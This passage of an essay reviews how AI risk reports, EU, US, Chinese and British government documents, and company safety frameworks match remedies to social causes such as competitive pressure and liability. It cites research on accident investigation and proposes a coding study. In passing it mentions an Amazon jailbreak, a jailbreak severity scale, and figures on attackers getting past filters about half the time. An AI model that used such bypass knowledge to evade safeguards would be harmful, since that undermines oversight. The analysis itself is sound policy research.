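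If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably score at or near 0 on this scale. That result would favor the company that drafted the scale, but the criterion isn't just self-serving, because CNAS had also proposed asking whether a jailbreak unlocks anything that isn't already available.

A shared scale could shorten the next argument, but it can't make the government give reasons. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it also calls for rules "codified in strong regulation" that apply equally to all leading developers. Another limitation is that the scale is about outsiders who get around a safeguard, while officials with authorized access to a model with fewer safeguards may not need a jailbreak.

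### Limits in software and limits in law

The best argument for technical limits is that they work immediately. A company can add a filter this week, while Congress may take years to decide whether agencies can buy location data. Software can also keep a record. Forethought notes that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than human officials, because they write out their reasoning, which other systems can search for suspicious behavior.

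Technical limits may also preserve a check that automation would otherwise remove, which is people's ability to refuse orders. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. An AI system trained to follow the law, rather than simply to obey, might also refuse, although nobody has settled which laws it should apply or how sure it must be before refusing.

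The main argument against letting companies set these limits concerns legitimacy as well as effectiveness. Voters didn't choose Amodei or Altman, and Hegseth has a point that elected governments should make military decisions. That point is weaker for domestic surveillance, because voters and courts are the usual check on a government that misuses its powers, and a government that can cheaply profile its opponents can weaken both.

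Statutes avoid the objection about legitimacy and bind every agency, whichever model it uses. Forethought suggests closing the gap that lets agencies buy personal data from brokers. One way would be to require a warrant to buy any record that an agency would need a warrant to seize. Congress could also write into law the rules on autonomous weapons, which are now set by a department directive that the department could withdraw at any time. The annual defense and intelligence bills have to pass, so they are a realistic place for such rules.

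Courts can then make officials justify what they did. The law Lin applied requires a written finding that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that didn't mention what alternatives it had considered, which helped her strike the designation down. But her ruling came six months after Hegseth's order, and the appeals court has since accepted the parallel designation. Anthropic also knew it had been harmed and could afford to sue, neither of which would be true of most people on a secret list.

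Procurement rules, which govern what agencies may buy and on what terms, could partly address that weakness. Congress could require every AI contract to include full logging, make the logs federal records, and have the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, inspect how agencies use AI in classified work. Automatic alerts could go to a court or congressional committee with the right clearances. If these terms applied to every supplier, a company wouldn't lose a contract by insisting on them, which would ease the competitive pressure that made it so easy for the department to replace Anthropic.

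These measures would not stop a government that is willing to defy both the courts and Congress. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to oversee classified work, and Forethought accepts that some rules would slow the government's adoption of AI. But a tool already scored the department's prompts to Claude for risk, so letting a congressional committee read such scores would take a new rule and hardly any new software.

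## What do government risk reports propose for the social causes they name?

Some of the risk reports that governments publish or commission propose institutional remedies for the social causes they name. Governments have more scope to do this than companies, which can't pass laws to restrain their rivals. But other government reports come from bodies that can't write rules or have agreed not to recommend any.

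Five documents cover most of that range: the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a 2024 US guide to generative AI, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and a November 2026 report by a committee of British MPs.

### An assessment without recommendations

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. The writers had full control over the content, but the report "does not make specific policy recommendations".

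The 2026 edition also covers less than the first. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2025 edition also treated market concentration as a systemic risk, meaning one that comes from widespread use of AI across society. The 2026 edition has sections on only two systemic risks, the effects on the labor market and on human autonomy. The writers narrowed the scope to complement other work, such as that of a new United Nations scientific panel, which is a fair reason. But law and market structure probably matter at least as much as the model for most of the subjects they dropped.

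The causes in the section on labor are mostly economic. One study estimates that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent in emerging ones. Research from Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but several other studies found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Bengio and colleagues warn that as computing gets cheaper, competition could put more pressure on employers to automate.

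Their paragraph on mitigations opens with two "technical measures": pacing deployment so that workers have time to adapt, and favoring AI that creates new tasks for people. Neither is a technical remedy as defined here. A company that deploys more slowly is making an organizational decision, and a law that slows down every company is an institutional remedy. The paragraph doesn't identify who would set the pace, which is the hard part because a firm that waits while its competitors automate may lose customers to them.

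The section on autonomy covers people who rely too much on AI. In one study, after three months of working with AI, clinicians were about 6 percent worse at detecting tumors without it. The proposed mitigations mainly aim to change users' habits. Schools could teach "AI literacy", and employers could run "reliance drills" to check whether staff trust the system too much. These remedies are social, but they don't address anyone who profits from the reliance. The section also names "organisational and governmental incentives to deploy AI systems quickly", which leave little time for careful evaluation, but none of the mitigations addresses those incentives. The section wouldn't lead readers to conclude that the hazard is under control, so this isn't quite a mismatch.

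Bengio and colleagues discuss social causes most directly in a section on institutional challenges. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victim of a fake sexual image, so the developer doesn't bear the full consequences. Courts may find it hard to trace a harm to a design choice when a developer, an app builder, the organization using the app and its customers all contributed to the harm. Bengio and colleagues also name the competitive pressure to put speed before safety, which Anthropic describes in its own policy. Governments face the same trade-off between speed and safety if they think other countries are being less careful.

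The report includes a paragraph on mitigations for each risk, but not for these challenges. It does list measures that several jurisdictions have started to require, including safety evaluations, public disclosures, incident reports and whistleblower protections. These measures mostly help outsiders find out what companies know, and would do much less for a company that is losing customers because it tests for longer.

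### Safety of the model and safety of the system

A week after the first edition came out, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticized it for focusing mainly on technical mitigation. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a discipline that has dealt with software in dangerous settings for decades. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, defines it as managing hazards through "analysis, design and management procedures". The factors she considers include managers' interests, the licensing of critical staff, and how the legal system affects accident investigations.

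Dobbe's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system, whose parts act together toward some goal.
2. An AI system includes the model, its software and its interface, but also operators, users, the people it affects and the organizations around them.
3. Reliability is a property of one part. A reliable model does what it should, time after time.
4. Tests of the model therefore can't show that the system is safe, and improving the model alone can't make it safe.

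The study of clinicians shows why a reliable model can still leave patients less safe. A hospital might use a model that never misses a tumor while it is running, and after three months its doctors might be worse at finding tumors themselves. If the model then went down for a day, patients would be less safe than they were before the hospital bought it. The hospital could reduce this danger without changing the model by having doctors read some scans unaided. An unreliable model can also be part of a safe system. A program that makes frequent errors in routine letters does little harm if a clerk has time to read each letter before it goes out.

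Dobbe acknowledged that the 2025 edition recognized competitive pressure, the information gap between companies and governments, and even the need for system safety. But he complained that these points didn't shape the analysis. System safety appeared at the start of the chapter on managing risk but not in the executive summary. He wanted assessors to integrate social factors from the start "rather than adding on" a few at the end. Rough has since set out this sociotechnical approach alongside the technical one in her briefing for the British Parliament.

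The last step of the argument is the hardest to accept in full, because a change to a model can make many systems safer, even if it can't guarantee that any one of them is safe. For example, if a developer removes knowledge about biological weapons from a model's training data, the model becomes less useful to an attacker in every system that contains it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering kept models from gaining dangerous capabilities.

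A hospital can analyze its own wards, but a developer that sells the same model to hospitals, banks and schoolchildren can't study all those systems before release. Dobbe sees this as a problem with the product more than with his method, and in the title of his conclusion he calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron". That seems too strong to me, since safety is a matter of degree. But if he is right about the first three steps, somebody other than the developer has to assess each important use, and a government report should identify who that is.

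### What the resilience chapter changed

The international report moved some way toward Dobbe's position over the following year. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described four layers of defense. The first three were safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after deployment. The fourth was societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. The update left that layer for the 2026 report, which has a chapter on it.

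The chapter groups measures by when they help. Before a biological attack, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. During an attack, health authorities can trace contacts, and afterward they can draw on vaccine stockpiles. For job losses, the measures include tracking which occupations are at risk, unemployment insurance, retraining and lifelong learning. The report's labor section left these social remedies out of its list.

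Bengio and colleagues also write that risks come both from the model itself and from its interactions with people, organizations and institutions, which is close to Dobbe's first two steps. Technical safeguards and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take up 18 of the 49 pages on risk management. Another 15 pages cover practices such as audits, incident reporting and deciding who is responsible for which risk. This edition therefore gives some space to matters outside the model, though page counts don't measure the quality of that coverage.

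Resilience measures such as vaccines and backups are well worth having, but most leave the cause of the hazard as strong as before. Unemployment insurance, for example, helps a translator who has lost her job, but her employer has the same reasons to replace the next translator. The exceptions are measures such as liability and insurance, which can make a developer pay for harm and so give it a reason to prevent it. The chapter mentions both only briefly, along with tax credits and public purchasing.

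Resilience also faces a market failure the report describes. Its benefits are spread across society, so nobody has much reason to pay for it. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, has offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for safeguarding societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but this covers a set of causes, and the part related to resilience is for "technical solutions". Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence on how well any of the chapter's measures work against AI risks.

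Dobbe could still object that the report adds resilience as an extra layer. The report describes defense in depth as a stack of independent safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. In a company under pressure, the safeguards may not be independent. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10 percent of dangerous cases after a normal launch and 50 percent after a rushed one, and the company rushes one launch in four. Each safeguard then misses 20 percent on average. Multiplying those averages gives a 0.8 percent chance that all three miss the same case. The real figure would be 3.2 percent, four times as high, because the same rush weakens all three.

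A fourth layer outside the company would help, since a launch date at OpenAI doesn't affect how carefully a laboratory screens DNA orders. But an assessor who examines each layer separately would miss the common cause of failure, and reducing the number of rushed launches might do more good than adding another safeguard. The writers caution that defense in depth may do less for systemic risks than for accidents and misuse.

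The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for safety research, made a similar change in July 2026 by adding societal resilience as a fourth area of research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The first three were assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after release. The fourth was added because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention wasn't enough. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the agenda, including staff of AI developers and government institutes. The research it proposes includes tracing harmful models in circulation, patching critical software faster, and identifying AI agents so that investigators can tell who is behind them. Much of this work is technical, although it protects society through measures outside the model.

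The same document acknowledges the limits of such work. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better ones won't be enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". For child sexual abuse material, it considers the science fairly mature and identifies standardization and adoption as the main obstacles. It offers no plan for the incentives because the consensus is a research agenda and "not a policy document". This exclusion doesn't count as a mismatch because it is stated openly. But it may be broader than necessary, since finding out which penalties or purchasing rules persuade developers to adopt a known safeguard would also be research.

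### Guidance from Washington, Beijing and Brussels

Three of the five documents tell organizations what to do, with very different amounts of law behind them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its generative AI profile in July 2024, under an executive order from President Biden. The profile listed twelve risks, from help with weapons to people's misplaced trust in AI, and just over 200 actions that organizations could take. Many of these actions were organizational, such as planning how to halt a dangerous system, and some concerned contracts with suppliers. The institute doesn't regulate companies, so the profile was always voluntary, and it has been mostly of historical interest since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Dobbe counted the revocation among the attacks on structures that might have helped to establish safety norms.

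China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, pairs risks, including social ones such as effects on employment, with both technical and governance measures. This format makes the third step of the test for a mismatch easier, because the drafters have to list a governance measure even when a filter is the obvious answer. But that measure may not address the cause. A call for better laws, for example, could be listed for almost any risk without committing a ministry to anything. The framework is also guidance and doesn't bind companies by itself.

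The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives companies the most detailed instructions. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies that sign it agree to allocate responsibility for risks within the organization and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The chapter also asks them to promote a healthy risk culture, one sign of which is that staff have incentives not to take excessive risks. None of Anthropic's governance commitments comes as close to addressing what a company rewards.

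These are organizational remedies, but the AI Act gives them institutional backing, because a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements some other way. Common rules should also make caution somewhat less of a competitive disadvantage. But the chapter doesn't remove the advantage of releasing first, so two companies that comply in full could still race to finish the required documentation.

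### Ten gaps in British law

The British report starts with the powers the government lacks. On October 13, 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave those companies. The MPs then immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later the committee, whose eleven members come from three parties, published its first report from the inquiry.

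The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it isn't a regulator. Companies let it test their models voluntarily. That arrangement doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if it disagrees with a company about whether a model is safe. The committee identifies ten gaps, which fall into four groups:

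- **Standards:** Britain has no definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.
- **Information:** It lacks statutory access to models, independent checks of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and mandatory incident reports.
- **Control:** It has insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use, no adequate power to restrict or halt deployment, and weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
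- **People:** Victims lack adequate ways to hold someone liable and get redress, and whistleblowers lack protection.

All ten call for institutional remedies, although several would lead to technical work. A rule on containment, for example, would require companies to isolate their test systems properly. The committee doesn't expect one law to be enough, so it suggests combining targeted rules, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It also states that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, a decision the international report doesn't assign to anyone.

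This report's remedy would closely match its diagnosis on the mismatch test, partly because the report describes the problem as the government's lack of power to halt a release, which makes creating that power the obvious remedy. We can't tell from this match whether the new power would weaken a developer's reasons to rush. It might, if every competitor faced it, but the committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. Britain could set conditions for selling a model there, but it would have much less control over one that people can download.

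The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they hadn't made any by mid-October, according to Rough.

Another parliamentary report looks more closely at unequal power in the market. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) objects that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. Those organizations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. For example, a local council that buys a system to flag suspicious benefit claims probably can't inspect how the developer trained it. If the contract makes the council pay for every mistake, the developer has less reason to prevent them. The committee wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for it, which would directly address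 developers' freedom to pass on liability.

Both committees can only make recommendations, and the government has so far taken up part of what the MPs asked for. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows how his proposals overlap with the report. Burnham wants developers to report incidents rapidly and independent experts to check how they manage risks, perhaps from inside the labs. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that the principles echoed many of the committee's own.

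But none of the four deals with liability or whistleblowers. Burnham called the four the start of a conversation and plans to pursue them through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Working through the G20 makes sense for a problem that crosses borders, but Britain could protect its own whistleblowers without an international agreement.

### Overlooked or out of bounds?

The five documents differ most in what their writers could ask for and whom they could ask.

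| Document | Mandate | Social causes named | Main remedies | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, International AI Safety Report | Assess the science without recommending policy | Competition, harm to third parties, unclear liability | Describes safeguards, company practices and resilience | Mostly unassigned |
| US generative AI profile | Suggest good practice | Misplaced trust, weak control over suppliers | Just over 200 technical and organizational actions | Organizations, voluntarily |
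| China's Framework 2.0 | Guide AI governance | Effects on employment | Technical measures paired with governance measures | Companies, users and the state |
| EU code, safety chapter | Show how to comply with the AI Act | Rewards for taking excessive risks | Testing, safeguards, clear responsibility, incident reports | Companies that sign, overseen by the AI Office |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Advise government on policy | Voluntary cooperation, weak liability, unprotected whistleblowers | New powers, duties and rights | Government and Parliament |

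A report may not propose an institutional remedy because its writers overlooked it or because they were unable to recommend it. The second explanation is usually right if the report names the cause, states the limits of its mandate, and describes the remedy without endorsing it. Bengio and colleagues do all of this for liability, so it would be unfair to accuse them of overlooking it. The accusation could also mislead readers into thinking that leading scientists had considered liability laws and found them unnecessary.

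But the rule against recommendations can't fully explain the report's balance, because it applies to filters as much as to laws. The report may not tell governments to require filters, but it can include evidence on how often attackers get past them. The November 2025 update put the figure at about half the time for sophisticated attackers with ten attempts. The 2026 report has nothing comparable for liability or insurance. Evidence about their effect on AI may not exist yet, but other dangerous industries have had liability and insurance for a long time. The next edition could assess whether liability made those industries safer, and by how much, without making a recommendation and without any change to its mandate.

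## How common is the mismatch?

Researchers have counted the remedies in AI risk documents and scored companies' safety frameworks, but neither exercise measures mismatches directly. The counts do show that these documents also prescribe non-technical remedies.

### What the documents prescribe

The MIT AI Risk Initiative took its 831 remedies from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The team looked for widely discussed documents with a structured list of remedies, and found more by following references and checking the work of prominent authors. The 13 include the first International AI Safety Report, the US generative AI profile, a draft of the EU's Code of Practice and a California bill that never became law.

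To build its categories, the team grouped the remedies from four of the documents, looked for remedies that didn't fit, revised the groups and tried them on a new document. After three rounds it had four categories, which covered all but 16 of the remedies.

| Category | Remedies | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Audits, staged release, monitoring after release |
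| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk committees, whistleblower protection |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Incident reports, outside access to models |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Filters, alignment training, protection of model weights |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | Safety culture, avoiding hype |

The 12 percent figure for technical remedies is probably too low, because the operational category includes some software, such as automatic detection of misuse. But even counting that whole category as technical would raise the share to only 48 percent. Aligning models with human values, perhaps the most typical technical remedy, accounts for 9 of the 831 remedies.

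The MIT figures fit a more careful version of the complaint better. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that framing AI risk as a technical problem favors technical interventions over "questions of rights, accountability, and remedy". The figures count against the claim about accountability, since about a fifth of the remedies concern disclosure and outside scrutiny. They are more consistent with the claim about rights, since only 19 remedies, from 5 of the 13 documents, give users ways to get an explanation, appeal a decision or seek redress.

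Remedies that act on money are rarer still. The closest subcategory is conflict-of-interest protections, which help a company's leaders put safety before profit, for example by limiting financial stakes or shielding leaders from shareholders. It contains 8 remedies from 3 documents, while risk management contains 125 from all 13. The documents prescribe many committees and procedures, but few remedies that would change what anyone gains from an early release.

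That 1 percent may be an underestimate. The team was looking for things organizations could do, so it would tend to miss changes in markets or liability law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also acknowledged in July 2025 that its method favors observable actions, and it listed "defusing competitive pressure" among the conditions researchers should investigate further. A document could therefore discuss competition at length and add little to the count.

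The scan also found far more remedies that call for testing and auditing (127) than for studying AI's effects on employment, politics and the distribution of power (28). Some of the 127 may examine social effects too, so the real gap is probably smaller. Google DeepMind researchers had already published a paper on "sociotechnical" evaluation, which looks beyond the model, in 2023. But only 7 of the 13 documents recommend assessing social impact, and we can't tell from a recommendation whether anyone carried it out.

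### Why the shares don't settle the question

Two government documents supplied 45 percent of the remedies. The US profile contributed 203 and a British guide to frontier AI safety contributed 170, while the California bill contributed 10. A document that divides its advice into small steps therefore counts for much more than a short one that would bind every large developer. The shares also don't reflect effort, because each remedy counts once, whether it might take hundreds of researchers years ("Align the model") or might take an afternoon (updating a list of risks).

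None of the 13 documents is a company's safety framework, system card or incident report, and those may well have a different mix of remedies. In OpenAI's plan of action after the Hugging Face breach, 28 of the 34 measures were purely technical on the most sensible reading. The plan contained a lot of security work because it responded to a break-in, but it still shows how much the answer depends on which documents we count.

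Other collections of remedies differ too. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) applies the MIT categories to responses to real incidents, and adds four categories and nine subcategories to cover them. Some of the responses weren't mitigations in the usual sense. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorts remedies from research papers. Its examples from AI safety include mathematical theory and methods for controlling robots, while those from AI ethics include audits, impact assessments and supply chain monitoring. Someone who sampled only the safety papers could easily conclude that the whole field prefers technical remedies.

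The main problem, which even a perfect sample would not fix, is that the share of technical remedies doesn't show whether remedies fit the problems diagnosed. For example, a document that blames a software bug and prescribes a patch contains only technical remedies, yet has no mismatch. Another document might blame competition between developers and prescribe an ethics board and staff training. Those remedies aren't technical, but they still don't address competition.

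Researchers can find mismatches only if they know which risks each remedy is meant to address. The MIT team recorded whether each document links its remedies to risks. Seven documents do so explicitly, and they supplied 539 of the 831 remedies. Two do so only implicitly, and the other four, including the International AI Safety Report, don't link them at all.

But a remedy can be linked to a risk without addressing its cause. One of the seven documents, for instance, pairs "implement AI alignment validation system" with the risk of an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. A model might end up with such goals because its developer didn't know how to train it better, or because managers skipped a check to meet a launch date. The pairing is sensible either way, but in the second case the remedy doesn't change the deadline that led managers to skip the check.

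The MIT team calls mapping remedies to risks "a critical next step". It singles out a 2024 study by Gipiškis and colleagues, which links measures to "risk sources". Risk sources seem much closer to causal factors, so the study's 83 measures would be a good place to start looking for mismatches.

The initiative's online database, *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, links each remedy to its source document, its supporting evidence and a category. It doesn't link remedies to causes, so researchers looking for mismatches would have to check the source documents.

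Another of the initiative's tools lets a reader choose a type of risk and see related research, incidents, governance documents and remedies. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* cautions that the data support only some comparisons between these collections. A further difficulty for us is that if one document names commercial pressure and another prescribes an audit for the same type of risk, the tool will show the two together, although neither document connects them.

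### What the scores of company frameworks add

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers the company documents that the MIT scan left out. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score better than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it.

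Overall scores were low, from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers deliberately set a demanding standard, so these scores don't mean the companies do only a fifth of what they should. Comparing different parts of the frameworks is more useful here.

Two of the four groups of criteria roughly correspond to technical and organizational remedies. "Risk treatment" covers security, safeguards against misuse and monitoring. "Risk governance" covers who decides, who checks the decision and what the company discloses. The median scores were 21 percent for treatment and 20 percent for governance. If frameworks were strong on technical remedies and weak on organizational ones, we would expect treatment to score much higher.

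The companies also split evenly, with six scoring higher on treatment and six on governance. Google DeepMind had the largest gap in favor of treatment, scoring 27 percent on treatment and 12 percent on governance. The AI company G42 had the largest gap in favor of governance, scoring 24 percent on treatment and 38 percent on governance, although SaferAI, the organization behind the study, had helped with G42's framework. The comparison is rough because one group of criteria may be harder to meet than the other. Still, the typical framework seems weak on both kinds of remedy.

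One of the weakest results concerns a largely technical problem. A framework should explain how the company will show that a model is safe if security and misuse safeguards aren't enough to contain it. The median score for remedies of this kind against loss of control was 6 percent, and companies typically described open research questions instead. For that hazard, companies usually haven't specified an adequate remedy of any kind.

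The organizational gaps are easier to fill because fairly good versions of most governance commitments already exist somewhere in the industry. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75 percent, compared with 54 percent if it did the same for treatment. But the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent, and seven companies scored 0 percent on internal audit.

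No company scored above 10 percent on looking for unknown risks. Most monitor two to four kinds of hazard that they chose in advance, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. A social cause that leads to some other kind of harm probably won't appear in a company's framework at all, so looking for mismatches there would miss it.

Nine of the twelve companies also scored 10 percent or less on explaining why they left hazards out. When a company gives no reason, readers can't tell whether it made a considered choice or overlooked the hazard.

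These scores measure companies' promises, which companies don't always keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good, so a company could get credit for hiring outside auditors and then choose lenient ones. A high score doesn't show that the promised remedies act on the causes the company named. Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's, for example, is for its May 2025 policy, which it has replaced.

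### What a direct test would involve

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) does something similar for a single document. It maps the risks that OpenAI prioritizes onto the 24 types in an MIT list, then analyzes what the framework requires the company to do. Its title gives the conclusion, which matters for counting mismatches because a remedy can fit the cause on paper and still be optional. But the study starts from risks rather than causes, and we can't judge how common mismatches are from one framework.

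A direct test would need a larger sample, chosen by a fixed rule. Famous cases are unsuitable because they are often famous for being unusual. Researchers could pick a date and collect the latest framework and system card from each of the twelve companies, every incident report those companies published in the year before that date, and 20 government risk reports.

One pair of coders would list the causes each document names, and a different pair would list its remedies. Keeping the two jobs apart matters, because someone who has just read about a new filter may describe the cause as the lack of a filter, which would guarantee a match. A third pair would then connect the two lists, assuming that each remedy works as intended. Every cause would end up in one of four groups:

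- A remedy in the document acts on it.
- The document assigns it to a named body with the power to act.
- The document openly leaves it out, or treats the hazard as unsolved.
- Nothing acts on it, although the document presents the hazard as addressed.

Only the last group contains mismatches. For each mismatch, the coders should also record which remedies the document prescribes for that hazard. If authors mostly respond to competition with ethics boards and training courses, mismatches could be common even though few of them involve technical remedies.

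The coders should treat technical causes in exactly the same way, because a high rate for social causes means little by itself. Some documents may neglect causes of every kind. These made-up results show why the comparison matters:

| Social causes with a mismatch | Technical causes with a mismatch | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | Authors neglect social causes in particular |
| 40% | 40% | The documents are thin throughout |
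| 10% | 10% | Mismatches are fairly rare |

The second and third results would both count against the idea that assessors diagnose social failures and then neglect them in favor of technical fixes. Before they see any data, the researchers should commit to these interpretations and decide how large a difference would matter. With 200 social causes and a mismatch rate of 25 percent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. In practice it would be wider, since causes from the same document tend to get similar treatment, so a 5-point gap between social and technical causes would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

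The coders also need to agree with one another more often than they would by chance. If two coders each decide that 90 percent of causes have a remedy, they would agree on 82 percent of causes even if they assigned their labels at random. Actual agreement of 88 percent would be only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for this, would be 0.33. The coders should ideally practice on spare documents until kappa reaches about 0.7, and publish their disagreements. The wide range of possible counts for OpenAI's plan suggests that reaching 0.7 would take several attempts.

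AI could do some of the reading. The AI assistants that the MIT team tried in 2025 missed some remedies, merged others and occasionally invented one. They were more useful for suggesting categories, which people then checked. Today's models are much stronger and might extract remedies reliably, but the researchers would have to test that first. Researchers from CSET and MIT ran a similar test for CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents before mapping over 950 governance documents. They have since extended the work to more than 1,000 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

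The hardest problem is that the test can't detect causes a document leaves out. The researchers should therefore report how many social causes each document names. For incident reports, they could compare those causes with the ones found in outside investigations, lawsuits and parliamentary inquiries.

In company documents, failing to mention a social cause may well be more common than naming one and prescribing a technical remedy. OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update and its plan after the Hugging Face breach both offer remedies for the failures they describe, but neither examines whether commercial pressure contributed. Two documents from one company are weak evidence. But if the pattern holds, a regulator shouldn't reward companies for a low mismatch rate, because they could lower it most easily by naming fewer causes.

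## Why do assessors prescribe technical remedies for social causes?

Accident investigators had this problem long before anyone assessed AI. They often trace an accident to how an organization works and then recommend a much smaller change. Researchers have interviewed investigators about this, counted their recommendations, and followed them to the people who received them.

### How accident investigators choose remedies

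Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Ideally, investigators identify the causes of an accident and then recommend ways to fix them. Earlier researchers had blamed departures from this ideal on biased thinking and politics. Lundberg and his colleagues found many other reasons, most of which resembled the factors behind organizational accidents. One was that many investigators stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those for which they could find a remedy that was practical at the time.

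Suppose a worn ladder rung snaps and a warehouse worker falls. Nobody had inspected the rung because the owner had cut the maintenance staff. An investigator who expects the owner to refuse to hire anyone may stop at the missing inspection and recommend a checklist. The report would pass the test for a mismatch, since every cause in it has a remedy, but only because the investigator left out the staff cuts, which seemed impractical to reverse.

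In *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014) looked at 289 recommendations from 55 investigations at a Swedish university hospital. They sorted these by who would have to act, then asked the managers who had commissioned the investigations, or their successors, what had happened to 254 of the recommendations.

| Who had to act | Recommendations | Known to have led to action |
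|---|---|---|
| One department alone | 175 | 82 (47%) |
| Another department or hospital management | 72 | 30 (42%) |
| Someone outside the hospital | 7 | 1 (14%) |

About 70 percent of the recommendations stayed inside one department. Wrigstad and colleagues attribute this to the investigation method, which traces a single line of events back to a root cause and so tends to find causes close to the patient. They also conclude that hospitals are more likely to carry out local recommendations. Their figures support that conclusion only weakly, because recommendations that involved another department were carried out almost as often as those that didn't. The investigators had a larger effect when they wrote the recommendations, because they hardly ever asked anything of anyone outside the hospital.

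*From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) studied England's national patient safety investigators, who have much more freedom. They are independent of the hospitals and regulators they examine, and they send nearly all their recommendations to national organizations. Their reports draw on methods such as AcciMap, which was developed from Rasmussen's layers. The researchers analyzed 22 reports from 2021 and 2022, held focus groups with 12 investigators and interviewed 11 senior people at organizations that receive the recommendations.

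Even so, 36 of the 39 recommendations were weak on a scale that ranks measures partly by how little they depend on people's continued effort. Typical examples were new policies and training, and investigators often asked an organization only to "consider" doing something. (The published breakdown covers only 11 of the 22 reports, so the count may not represent all of them.) The investigators sometimes knew of a better remedy, but one told the researchers that there wasn't always the money or political support to carry it out. Another reported softening recommendations that recipients had called unachievable. Recipients complained that the recommendations lacked a business case and came from too many organizations.

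These weak recommendations were administrative, not technical. A new policy or training course probably meets the least resistance in a hospital, while a filter or another round of model training may be easier in an AI company. Assessors may therefore prefer whatever is easiest to get done, rather than technology in particular. That would also help explain why procedures outnumber technical remedies in the MIT count.

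### Mandate and power

AI risk assessments may prescribe technical remedies for social causes because their writers had a limited mandate. If so, we would expect the documents to state that limit, and the same writers to recommend laws when asked. The International AI Safety Report meets the first expectation, since it states that it makes no policy recommendations.

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) is a risk framework for India, unrelated to OpenAI's model of the same name. It counts a hazard as an "AI safety risk" only if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. A malicious deepfake qualifies, because better guardrails could have stopped the user. The framework excludes job disruption, digital addiction and the decline of people's thinking skills, because they "cannot be solved through technical iteration alone". Aggarwal and colleagues accept that the excluded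 harms include some of the gravest threats from AI.

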